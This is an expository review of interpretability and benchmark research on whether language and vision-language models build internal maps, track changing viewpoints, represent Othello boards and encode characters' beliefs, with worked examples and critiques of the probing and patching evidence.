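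Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which statements could be added to each set without contradiction, and it scored 0.21 for consistency. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would perform.

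### Assembling a map from a walk

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues later found a similar contrast between random walks and planned routes in a smaller world (*Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, 2025). They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 4×4 grids whose squares had random two-letter names. The names changed from grid to grid, so a model couldn't memorise a map and had to assemble one from the walk in its prompt.

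For example, in the walk "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH", the offsets are (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). They add up to zero, so the next name must be "ab". The walk hasn't gone directly from "gh" to "ab" before, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier step.

A model trained on random walks learned to close loops. It also predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids, which were larger than any in its training. By the eighth of the model's twelve layers, a linear probe could recover the coordinates of squares with an R² of about 0.93. The team also set the hidden states of all earlier direction words to zero, one layer at a time. On loops of four to twelve steps, the model almost always failed when the team did this at an early layer, but always succeeded when they did it at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the information the model needed from the direction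 words had already moved to other tokens.

Models that learned to output shortest routes had no such turning point and relied on the direction words through all twelve layers. One was trained on walks that visited every square exactly once. It solved its own task perfectly but found only 3.6% of the routes from one edge of a 5×5 grid to the opposite edge. Its hidden states were almost identical for squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. This may be a shortcut that suited the symmetrical training walks, but a map needs to distinguish those squares. Further training on random walks improved the model's results, but it still relied on the direction words.

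The evidence for a map in the first model is stronger than a probe alone could provide, because closing a loop requires the offsets to cancel. But the team never changed a square's coordinates inside the model to see whether its answer changed accordingly, so the model may not use those coordinates after layer 8.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the walks themselves. Baumgartner and colleagues gave their two kinds of model different tasks as well as different data. Vafa and colleagues used the same task throughout, but their random-walk model trained on 91 million sequences and their shortest-route model on 2.9 million. Random walks could plausibly help, though, because they reach the same corner from many directions and include wrong turns, while shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

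### A city described one pair at a time

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on descriptions of an invented city, 100 kilometres across, with 1,024 places. The training sentences stated the distance and compass bearing from one place to another but never gave coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model estimated distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%, compared with 2.63% after training on 40%.

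One distance and one bearing from a known place are enough to locate a new one, by the same addition that located the fork. The model had far more information than this. If the data covered every pair of places, even the smaller training set related each place to about 400 others, many of them across the city. "Local" in the paper's title means that each sentence describes only two places, which may be far apart.

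A neural-network probe located places it had not been trained on with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres for the original Qwen model. Even without a probe, distances between the hidden states correlated at about 0.9 with distances in the city. A similar comparison for countries in GPT-Neo gave a correlation of only about 0.2.

The team then trained the model on shortest routes, written as instructions such as "go north on r5 for 2km". The training data left out all routes between any two of a set of 200 places, but included routes linking those places to others. The model found the exact shortest route for 84% of the omitted pairs.

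In a separate experiment, Xia and colleagues left the 200 places out of the route training. The model never found an exact shortest route between them, but its routes began an average of about 5 kilometres from the correct starting point, compared with 49 kilometres for a model that had skipped the training on distances and bearings. Locations learned from one kind of sentence helped with another kind of problem, as Yetman's standard for a map requires, but not enough to produce a correct route.

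The model handled changes of route poorly, a weakness like the one in Manhattan. The team took 10,000 routes the model had predicted correctly, replaced the road at one step with a different road, and let the model continue. The next road it chose was available from its new position in only 12% of cases. When the team changed the distance travelled at that step instead, the figure was 59%. The model recovered better at points where the training routes often turned, which suggests it had learned the road network well only around frequently used junctions.

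These failures are compatible with a probe reading the model's position along a route with an R² of 0.99. The probe's average error was 3 kilometres, and this city has a road every kilometre. Across a city 100 kilometres wide, R² can be high even when the error is too large to identify the street.

### Grids and drawings in general-purpose models

Most of these route models are small transformers trained on a single world. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) tested general-purpose models on grids described only in text. When "left" and "forward" had fixed meanings on the grid, GPT-4o wrote correct instructions for 89% of coordinate paths and Qwen-72B for all of them. Most models did much worse when these words depended on which way a traveller was facing.

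Another task listed the coordinates of coloured blocks and asked what they formed, such as a green cube three blocks wide. Models usually named the colours correctly but had more trouble with the shapes. GPT-4o scored 53 out of 100 for shape, and Gemini-3-Pro scored 87. One description turned a solid of 3×3×8 blocks into ten columns of seven, which has nearly the right number of blocks (70 instead of 72) but the wrong shape.

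Gemini-3-Pro solved all the basic navigation tasks, but it scored 0.62 out of 1 when Sidhu and Hockenmaier asked it to follow directions, pick out two structures from one list of blocks, and say where the first was relative to the second. It sometimes confused similar shapes, mixed up front and back, or made small errors in the relation between the structures. These are different kinds of mistake, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model lacked a consistent layout. High scores are also hard to interpret. After training on 3,000 examples of the task, a model with fewer than a billion parameters scored 89 for shape, slightly higher than Gemini.

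In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked eight open models, trained only on text and code, to write short programs that draw on a canvas of 24×24 squares. When the prompt gave the position and size of every shape, the drawings matched the description almost perfectly. A model can do this by copying each shape's numbers into the program, without relating the shapes to one another.

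When the prompt named an object or scene and left the arrangement open, the quality of the drawings varied much more. Two models that can process images rated the drawings out of 5. The eight models' averages ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 with one rating model and from 2.87 to 4.33 with the other, but both put the eight in the same order. When two human annotators agreed on which of two drawings was better and the rating model scored the drawings differently, the stricter rating model matched the humans' choice 82% of the time and the more lenient one 77%. As on Martorell's grid, the format made a difference, and ratings rose by 0.37 points on average when the models wrote in SVG, a common web graphics format they had probably encountered in training.

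The team also checked whether the hidden states contained a planned layout before the models wrote any code. They divided the canvas into 36 cells and trained a linear probe to predict how often a model would draw in each cell over repeated attempts. The probe did better than one that used only the words of the prompt.

For two of the models, the team then split the layout each tended to draw for a prompt into a part shared with the other seven models and a part specific to that model. Probes predicted the shared part with an R² of 0.55 and 0.57, but the specific part with an R² of no more than 0.005. Before a model draws "a house on a hill", its hidden states therefore seem to contain the arrangement that most models would choose, with the house above the hill, but not the particular layout that this model will draw.

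To study what happens during drawing, the researchers interrupted the same two models after their first drawing command. They then added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with new coordinates that moved the shape into an area the original drawing left empty. GLM-4 32B went on drawing in 44% of cases after an unchanged command and in 85% after a moved one. Gemma 2 27B did so in 2.5% and 41% of cases, respectively.

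Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models keep track of the drawing as it develops instead of carrying out a fixed plan. The tracking claim is well supported, since the edits changed only the digits of the coordinates. The claim that the models don't follow a fixed plan is doubtful. The researchers predict that a model with a plan would treat a displaced shape as an error to correct, and drawing more after the displacement could be such a correction. The edits also don't show whether the layout that the probe found before drawing influenced the result, because they changed the code and not the hidden states.

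## Turning the viewpoint without seeing

On a table or grid with fixed axes, the fork stays above the plate throughout the description. But relations like "left of me" change whenever the observer turns, as in the example of Anna and her cup. Egocentric updating means keeping these relations correct through each turn.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, used a set of text-only problems called VRUBench to test whether models can follow a turning viewpoint. In one problem, someone in a room sees a plate. She turns left by 90° and sees a faucet, turns right by 180° and sees a wardrobe, and turns left by 360° and sees the wardrobe again. The model must then say what she sees after turning left by 90°.

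### A rotation problem as arithmetic

The first heading is 0°, and each new heading is the previous one plus the turn, with right turns positive and left turns negative. If the result is below 0° or at least 360°, adding or subtracting 360° brings it back into range.

| Turn | Calculation | Heading | Object seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0° | plate |
| Left 90° | 0 − 90 = −90 | 270° | faucet |
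| Right 180° | 270 + 180 = 450 | 90° | wardrobe |
| Left 360° | 90 − 360 = −270 | 90° | wardrobe |
| Left 90° | 90 − 90 = 0 | 0° | ? |

The table already has an object at 0°, so the answer is the plate. If the table had no object at the final heading, the answer would be "unknown".

This method needs one number for the heading and a list of up to four objects, and no part of it resembles a view of the room. The list is allocentric because each object keeps its heading when the observer turns. An egocentric method would label the objects "front", "right", "behind" and "left" and change the labels at every turn. After a right turn of 90°, "front" becomes "left" and "right" becomes "front". The two methods always give the same answers, so correct answers can't show which one a model uses or whether it uses a picture.

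Many problems in VRUBench don't require either method. Each turn is to the left or right by 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360°. If these are all equally likely, 40% of final turns are 0° or 360°, and in those problems the answer is the last object mentioned.

"Unknown" is also often correct. A turn leaves the heading unchanged with a probability of 0.4 and leads to each of the other three headings with a probability of 0.2. After the first turn, the observer has seen one heading with a probability of 0.4 and two with a probability of 0.6. The second turn then leads to a new heading with a probability of

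0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The same calculation gives about 0.38 for three turns, 0.31 for four and 0.25 for five.

A simple shortcut combines these two facts by repeating the last object if the final turn is 0° or 360° and answering "unknown" otherwise. It should solve about 88% of two-turn problems and 65% of five-turn problems without ever adding two angles.

### Results on VRUBench

VRUBench has 19,591 problems with two to five turns. Yang and colleagues tested language models and vision-language models, which can also process images but received only text here. In the table, "thinking" means that a model could write out its reasoning before answering. The other models had to answer at once. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The first two rows are estimates that assume all turns are equally likely.

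| | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 48 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 35 |
| Shortcut | 88 | 78 | 71 | 65 | 75 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.4 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 41.3 | 36.2 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 | 40.0 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3 | 49.1 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.6 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 72.8 |
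| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.1 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 81.3 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 97.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.2 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 93.2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 86.3 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

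When the models answered without thinking, none did much better than the shortcut. Qwen2.5-32B's scores are close to the shortcut's at every length, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's are close to those of a program that always answers "unknown". Similar scores don't prove that either model works this way. Breaking the scores down by final turn would help settle this, because a model that tracks headings should also do well when the last turn is 90° back towards something already seen.

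Qwen3-VL-32B with thinking scores far above the shortcut and hardly gets worse with more turns. Sample outputs from the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B use the arithmetic from the table above, starting with a heading of 0° and writing a sum after each turn. But written reasoning doesn't always involve headings. Qwen3-8B's solution to a problem about a window and a mirror used the fact that the same turn from the window had led to the mirror before.

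The researchers stopped the models' reasoning after 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered some scores because longer problems take more words to work through. Qwen3-32B with thinking fell from 81.3% on two turns to 39.3% on five, well below its score without thinking. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the limit cut off a model's reasoning, so some of the decline could be due to mistakes in the reasoning.

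The paper concludes that vision-language models "consistently" outperform language models, and that training on images therefore helps even when the test contains none. But in its own results, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.8% and its vision-language counterpart only 59.8%. With thinking enabled, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 also scored slightly higher than its counterpart, 44.8% against 43.1%. The vision-language version did better in most other pairs, sometimes by a wide margin. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on images, though, because the two versions usually differ in other ways too.

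The perfect human score comes from 20 master's students, who each answered 1,000 problems. Two students answered each of the 10,000 problems in the sample, and they always agreed. The paper doesn't say whether the students could take notes.

People can do much worse on simpler problems. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people short stories such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around" and asked them to choose between two endings for a sentence about the result. Turning around doesn't change what is north of Ali, but people chose correctly only 58% of the time with nearby objects such as paintings and 64% with distant places such as cities. When the stories used egocentric terms such as "in front of", people scored 67% and 75%. People in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, so inattention doesn't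 seem to explain all of them. The result from twenty careful students is therefore evidence that people can solve rotation problems perfectly, but not that they usually do.

### Reading the heading from hidden states

To find out what the models compute before they answer, Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each instruction to turn. The probes identified the direction and angle of the turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers. This is unsurprising because the instruction includes both.

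The heading after each turn is a better test because the text never states it. Probes were much less accurate at predicting this heading in every layer. They did better on vision-language models than on language models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy rose over the first 20 of 28 layers and then declined.

Even this test includes some easy cases, because the heading after the first turn depends on that turn alone and can be decoded without a running total. First turns make up more than a quarter of the turns in VRUBench. Neural-network probes scored higher than linear ones, with the same pattern across layers and models, but a neural-network probe could do part of the addition itself.

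In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found even less information about orientation. They used a separate set of problems with rotations, reflections and other people's viewpoints, and models had to answer without written reasoning. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B got 23% to 28% right, which they describe as near chance. Linear probes for orientation had an R² below 0.15 in every layer, whereas probes for coordinates reached about 0.4 on problems that involved moving around. The problems had up to ten steps and more kinds of transformation than VRUBench, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that models of this size have at best a fragile record of which way an observer faces.

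### Path patching and the heads it finds

To find which parts of the model produce the answer, Yang and colleagues used path patching, a version of activation patching that tests a single route through the network.

They began with pairs of prompts that differ only in the direction of the last turn. In the plate problem, the original prompt ends with a left turn of 90° and the answer is "plate". The altered prompt ends with a right turn of 90°, to a heading of 180°, where the observer hasn't looked yet, so the answer is "unknown". The procedure has three steps:

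1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activity of every attention head.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the altered prompt. Keep all other heads as they were in the original run.
3. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from the original answer towards the altered one.

The preference, d, is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the altered answer. The effect of the head is

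effect = (d_patched − d_original) / (d_altered − d_original)

Suppose d is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered prompt and 2.5 after patching. The effect is then (2.5 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.25, so patching this head alone moves the preference a quarter of the way to its value on the altered prompt. An effect of 0 means that replacing the head's output did not change d.

Yang and colleagues excluded pairs in which both prompts have the same answer. This removed every final turn of 0°, 180° or 360°, because turning left or right by these angles leads to the same heading. The remaining pairs all end in a turn of 90° or 270°, so the shortcut can't distinguish the two prompts.

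In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only a few of the 784 heads had a sizeable effect, and most of these were in layers 21 to 28. Disabling the heads with the largest effects sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random heads hardly affected it. The researchers then assigned roles to some of the important heads by looking at their attention patterns:

- A "proposal head" in layer 22 attends to all the possible answers in the prompt, including "unknown".
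- Two "decision heads", in layers 23 and 26, attend mostly to the answer the model goes on to give.
- An "unknown head" in layer 27 attends strongly to the word "unknown", even after the decision heads have settled on an object.

Attention patterns alone are weak evidence for such roles, but Yang and colleagues tested the last one further. When the prompt told the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "sad", instead of "unknown", the head didn't attend strongly to the replacement word, but it did attend to the Chinese word for "unknown". Disabling the head reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%. They suggest that training models to admit uncertainty may have produced this head, but they don't test this.

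The head seems to carry some information about the turn, or about what earlier layers computed from it. Path patching replaces the head's output for one turn with its output for the opposite turn, which would have no effect if the two outputs were the same. The head therefore can't be contributing only a constant preference for "unknown".

Early heads may also help compute the heading despite their near-zero effects. An early head might add up the turns and pass the heading to a decision head, but path patching keeps the decision head's output fixed and so blocks this route. The method is therefore poor at finding heads that compute the heading, though it is good at finding those that act on the answer directly.

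### Does the model fail to connect headings and objects?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the viewpoint but fail to bind it to the object seen there, so they hallucinate an answer. In the table for the plate problem, this corresponds to having the right heading but looking up the wrong row. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for questions such as "Is X to the left or right of Y?", which require a model to recover both positions and also track which object it is locating and which is the reference point.

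The evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the model has the wrong heading. The probes often couldn't read the right heading even in the best layers. The paper doesn't report whether the model still names the wrong object on problems where a probe reads the final heading correctly. That comparison could separate the two explanations.

Most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mistakes were wrong answers of "unknown", which "hallucination" also doesn't describe. "Unknown" should be the right answer to about 35% of the problems, but the model gave it 66% of the time. At least 31% of its answers must therefore be wrong "unknowns", which make up about three-fifths of its errors. Its "unknown" in the plate problem, for instance, could be due to a failure to match the heading to the plate or to a general bias towards answering "unknown". The paper doesn't report whether accuracy improved when the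 team disabled the "unknown" head, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

Some errors occur even when the model doesn't need to combine turns. In another problem, the observer sees a receiver, turns right by 180° and sees a clock, turns left by 180° and sees the receiver again, and finally turns right by 0°. The model answered "clock", although it only needed to repeat the last object.

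The team's main evidence that the late heads are at fault comes from further training. They trained only the 32 heads with the largest effects and left the rest of the model unchanged:

| | VRUBench | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.6 | 62.5 | 25.5 |
| after training 32 heads | 80.1 | 62.9 | 26.2 |
| after training the whole model | 88.5 | 61.5 | 19.7 |
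| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.7 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| after training 32 heads | 78.7 | 60.3 | 48.4 |
| after training the whole model | 96.3 | 55.6 | 35.8 |

Training only the selected heads preserved the models' general abilities much better than training the whole model. It also raised the 7B model's score on viewpoint questions in SpinBench, an image-based test, from 44.8% to 48.4%, even though the training problems contained only text.

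The 79% and 80% scores are weak evidence that the earlier layers already had the right heading and the late heads only had to learn to use it. They are only slightly above the 75% that the shortcut should reach, and the training problems came from the same generator as the test. The heads may mostly have learned when to repeat the last object and when to answer "unknown". The paper doesn't report results from training 32 other heads, so it's unclear how much the choice of heads mattered. The 96.3% after training the whole 7B model is much harder to explain with the shortcut, but that training also changed the layers that would compute the heading.

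Researchers could learn more from a causal test that changes the heading in the middle layers from 0° to 90° during the plate problem and checks whether the answer changes from "plate" to "wardrobe". If it did, the model would be able to look up an object by its heading, and the weak step would be the addition. If the answer stayed the same, either the lookup fails or the model doesn't use the direction the probe found.

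### Other tests in text

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models, in eight languages, about simulated homes. The models often recalled facts about individual objects, but did far worse when they had to convert between a room's directions and a person's view or work out the effect of a rotation. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from about 89% on object facts to about 25% on these harder questions. Prompting models to reason step by step raised DeepSeek's score on the viewpoint questions by 32 percentage points but lowered the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16.

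In a pilot, native speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory. That seems doubtful, because people who guess between a few directions should sometimes be right, and GPT-4o scored 32% in English. Unclear questions or overly strict scoring could also explain the zeros, and either would make the models' low scores harder to interpret.

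Written reasoning shows more directly, though not completely, where models go wrong. In Sidhu and Hockenmaier's navigation tasks, models usually began with the correct convention, that someone facing north on a map has east on her right, but lost track of it as they continued through the instructions. One model stated that a traveller facing west had east on the right, which is impossible, and then correctly concluded that a right turn would leave the traveller facing north. The written explanation can't have been the full basis for that answer.

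### Models that see the scene

If the difficulty came only from lacking an image, models should do well when they can see the scene. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed four OpenAI models a room from above, with a person and one or two symbols on the floor. A symbol that looks like a 6 to the viewer can look like a 9 to the person. The table shows how often three of the models were right, by the angle between the viewer's facing direction and the person's.

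| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? | o4-mini | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| Which symbol does the person see? | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| Is it on the person's left or right? | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| Which symbol is on the person's left (or right)? | o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

GPT-4o seems to have mostly reported its own left and right, which is correct when the person in the picture faces the same way as the viewer and wrong when the person faces the viewer. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, often did best near 0° and 180° and worse in between, except when a question combined a symbol's identity with its side. Prunty and colleagues suggest that these models use a mirroring rule, swapping left and right when a person faces the viewer. This gives the correct side at 180° but fails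 at 90°. If a person faces the right edge of the picture, something directly above her in the picture is on her left, but the viewer sees it as neither left nor right of her.

Some of the failures at intermediate angles may have a different cause. In a control task, the models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, especially when she faced a corner, although the question is ambiguous in that case. o4-mini also did worse at intermediate angles when it only had to say whether the person could see the symbol, which doesn't require swapping left and right.

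The team also used the Director Task, in which a "director" on the far side of a set of shelves asks for an object, such as the leftmost book. When the director's left and right were the reverse of the model's, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 11%, and o3's from 85% to 77%. The models made fewer errors overall when the shelves were drawn with text characters, but the pattern was similar, so difficulty reading the images can't be the whole explanation.

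Many vision-language models tend to answer from the camera's viewpoint. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 103 models on what a string of characters would look like from the position of a toy monkey elsewhere in the scene. About 76% of all answers gave the string as it appeared from the camera. Fewer of the wrong answers were similar-looking characters than would be expected if the models had rotated the string and then misread it.

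Newer models can still make errors of this kind, but how often they do depends heavily on the wording of the test. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, used a Director Task in which a partition hides the largest block from the director, who then asks the model to "move the largest block". Five of six models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, choices of the hidden block rose by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six models, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. GPT-6 Astra, tested only with the extra question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

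The extra question had little effect when the researchers asked which block the director meant rather than which block the model would move. Stating what the director knew and referred to also nearly eliminated replies that described the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. The models could evidently work out the director's view, but sometimes took the request to be about their own view. This task requires working out what a partition hides, not how left and right change with a turn, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have overcome the problem at intermediate angles.

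### Supplying the orientation

Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, tried to correct the bias toward the viewer's perspective in the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B. When asked whether something was on the left or right from the viewpoint of a person in the picture, the original model answered every item correctly if the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, and every item incorrectly if the person faced the opposite way.

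The model was trained to produce and use two sets of new tokens added to its vocabulary. Body tokens encode the positions of a person's shoulders and hips, followed by one of eight directions. If the right shoulder is farther right in the picture than the left one, the person is facing away from the viewer, so the person's left and right match the viewer's. Object tokens encode each object's position and facing direction, and also work for chairs and animals. On items with an opposed viewpoint, accuracy rose from 0% to between 95% and 100% with the body tokens and to 80% with the object tokens.

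Leonard and Murray argue that fully overcoming the bias requires the dedicated tokens. But the same information in ordinary words raised the model's accuracy to 85% in the first case and 80% in the second, so the object tokens had no advantage on these items. Judging by the scores, there were probably only about ten items with an opposed viewpoint, so one item changes the score by about ten points. On photographs of people from a separate collection, words did slightly better than the body tokens.

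The test also doesn't require rotation at every angle. Since the original model was always wrong when the viewpoints were opposed, it could have reached 100% by swapping left and right whenever the person faced the viewer. The new tokens may have taught it only when to make that swap.

The original model already had some information about orientation. Leonard and Murray found units whose activity varied smoothly with the person's direction, and training increased the number of these units. However, about one in twenty units would meet their selection criterion by chance, and they didn't intervene on the units they found, so it's unclear whether the model used the information.

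Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, instead have other software do the turning. Separate vision programs estimate where the objects are and which way a person faces, and a fixed calculation converts the positions into that person's frame of reference. In a two-dimensional example, suppose a man stands at (2, 3) facing east and a bag is at (2, 5). Subtracting his position from the bag's gives (0, 2). His forward direction is (1, 0) and his right is (0, −1), so the two dot products are

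forward: 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0

right: 0 × 0 + 2 × (−1) = −2

The bag is 2 units to his left. The language model then receives the converted coordinates as text, without the image, and uses them to answer. This improved accuracy on questions about another viewpoint by roughly 10%.

Before building the system, the team tested models on such questions without the image or any coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B became 14.8% less accurate on questions about the camera's view but 1.1% more accurate on questions about other viewpoints. The improvement is too small to show that the image does harm, but the model clearly gained nothing from the image on those questions. When given coordinates instead of the image, the model only had to check whether a number was positive or negative.

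## Whose view: players, characters and believers

Problems about turning depend on where things are relative to an observer. In games and stories, a model may instead need to record whose disc is on a square or which character believes what.

### Mine, yours or empty

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F4", and the model received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The trained model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was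 only 0.02% when the team left out all games with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while small neural-network probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. A neural-network probe can compute some of the answer itself, but the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained copy of the transformer. The trained model's hidden states therefore encoded the board, though apparently not linearly.

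Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and changed only the labels. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy reached 99% by the middle layers and peaked at 99.6%. Linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

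To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's.

| Disc | Turn | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | 1 | 1 | black |
| yours | black | −1 | 1 | white |
| mine | white | 1 | −1 | white |
| yours | white | −1 | −1 | black |

The colour depends on whether m and t agree, a relation called an exclusive-or, so neither number determines it alone. If the hidden state stores m and t along two separate directions, a linear probe computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases give −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, no choice of weights works.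 A neural-network probe can compute |m + t|, which is 2 for black and 0 for white.

The 75% score fits this explanation. In the data from Li and colleagues, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours of the discs would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%.

Labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because a legal move always traps "yours" between two of "mine", whichever player moves next. If the labels were "black" and "white", the rule would have to change every turn.

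### Changing a disc

To test whether the model uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the hidden states in small steps until their probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square at every layer.

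On 1,000 test positions, the unedited model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. The stepwise edits reduced this to 0.12 and the simple additions to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been recalling moves from its training. This is much stronger evidence that the model represents the board than legal predictions alone, because Vafa and colleagues showed that a program can sometimes predict legal moves without tracking the board.

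The model has another way of finding moves besides using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, they could often read the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and many of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, averaging 0.11 errors, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

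### How squares and discs combine

The linear probes find 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for a simpler structure behind them. Its probe has one vector per square and one per label, and combines the two by multiplication.

Take a board with only two squares, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the labels be mine = (1, 1), yours = (1, −1) and empty = (−1, 0). Multiplying each number in a square's vector by each number in its label's vector gives a small table, and adding the tables for all squares gives one table for the whole board. If A is "mine" and B is "yours", the result is:

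| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Row for A | 1 | 1 |
| Row for B | 1 | −1 |

The dot product of square A's row, (1, 1), with each label is 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty", so the square is read as "mine". When the turn passes to the other player, only the second column changes sign.

The real probe used 52 numbers per square and two per label, and reached 99% accuracy with just over half as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes. In a version with 64 numbers per square, the products of square and label vectors almost exactly matched the directions of separately trained linear probes. Edits based on these products changed the predicted moves with almost no errors, even for several squares at once. However, the team tried many edit strengths for each test position, so these results are probably close to a best case.

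The vectors for the squares lie on a saddle-shaped surface, with the board's rows and columns in order. This makes the code slightly more like a depiction than 192 unrelated directions would be. But the edits changed only what a square held, so they don't show that the model uses this arrangement.

### What Noor believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for similar records of what characters believe. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a statement about the milk to each story, ran Mistral-7B-Instruct on the result, and trained linear probes on the output of each attention head. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor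 would believe it.

| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | It's almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | It's oat milk | no | no |
| no | It's almond milk | yes | no |
| no | It's oat milk | no | yes |

Many heads carried enough information to predict whether the statement was true. For the character's belief, most heads were no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. The table suggests a possible reason: whether the statement is true depends only on which milk it names, while whether it matches Noor's belief depends on the combination of that and whether she saw the swap. This is another exclusive-or, so a linear probe could not read her belief from a head that carried the two facts separately. The heads above 80% must carry some combination of them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many heads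 in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video, also carry a character's belief in a form that linear probes can read.

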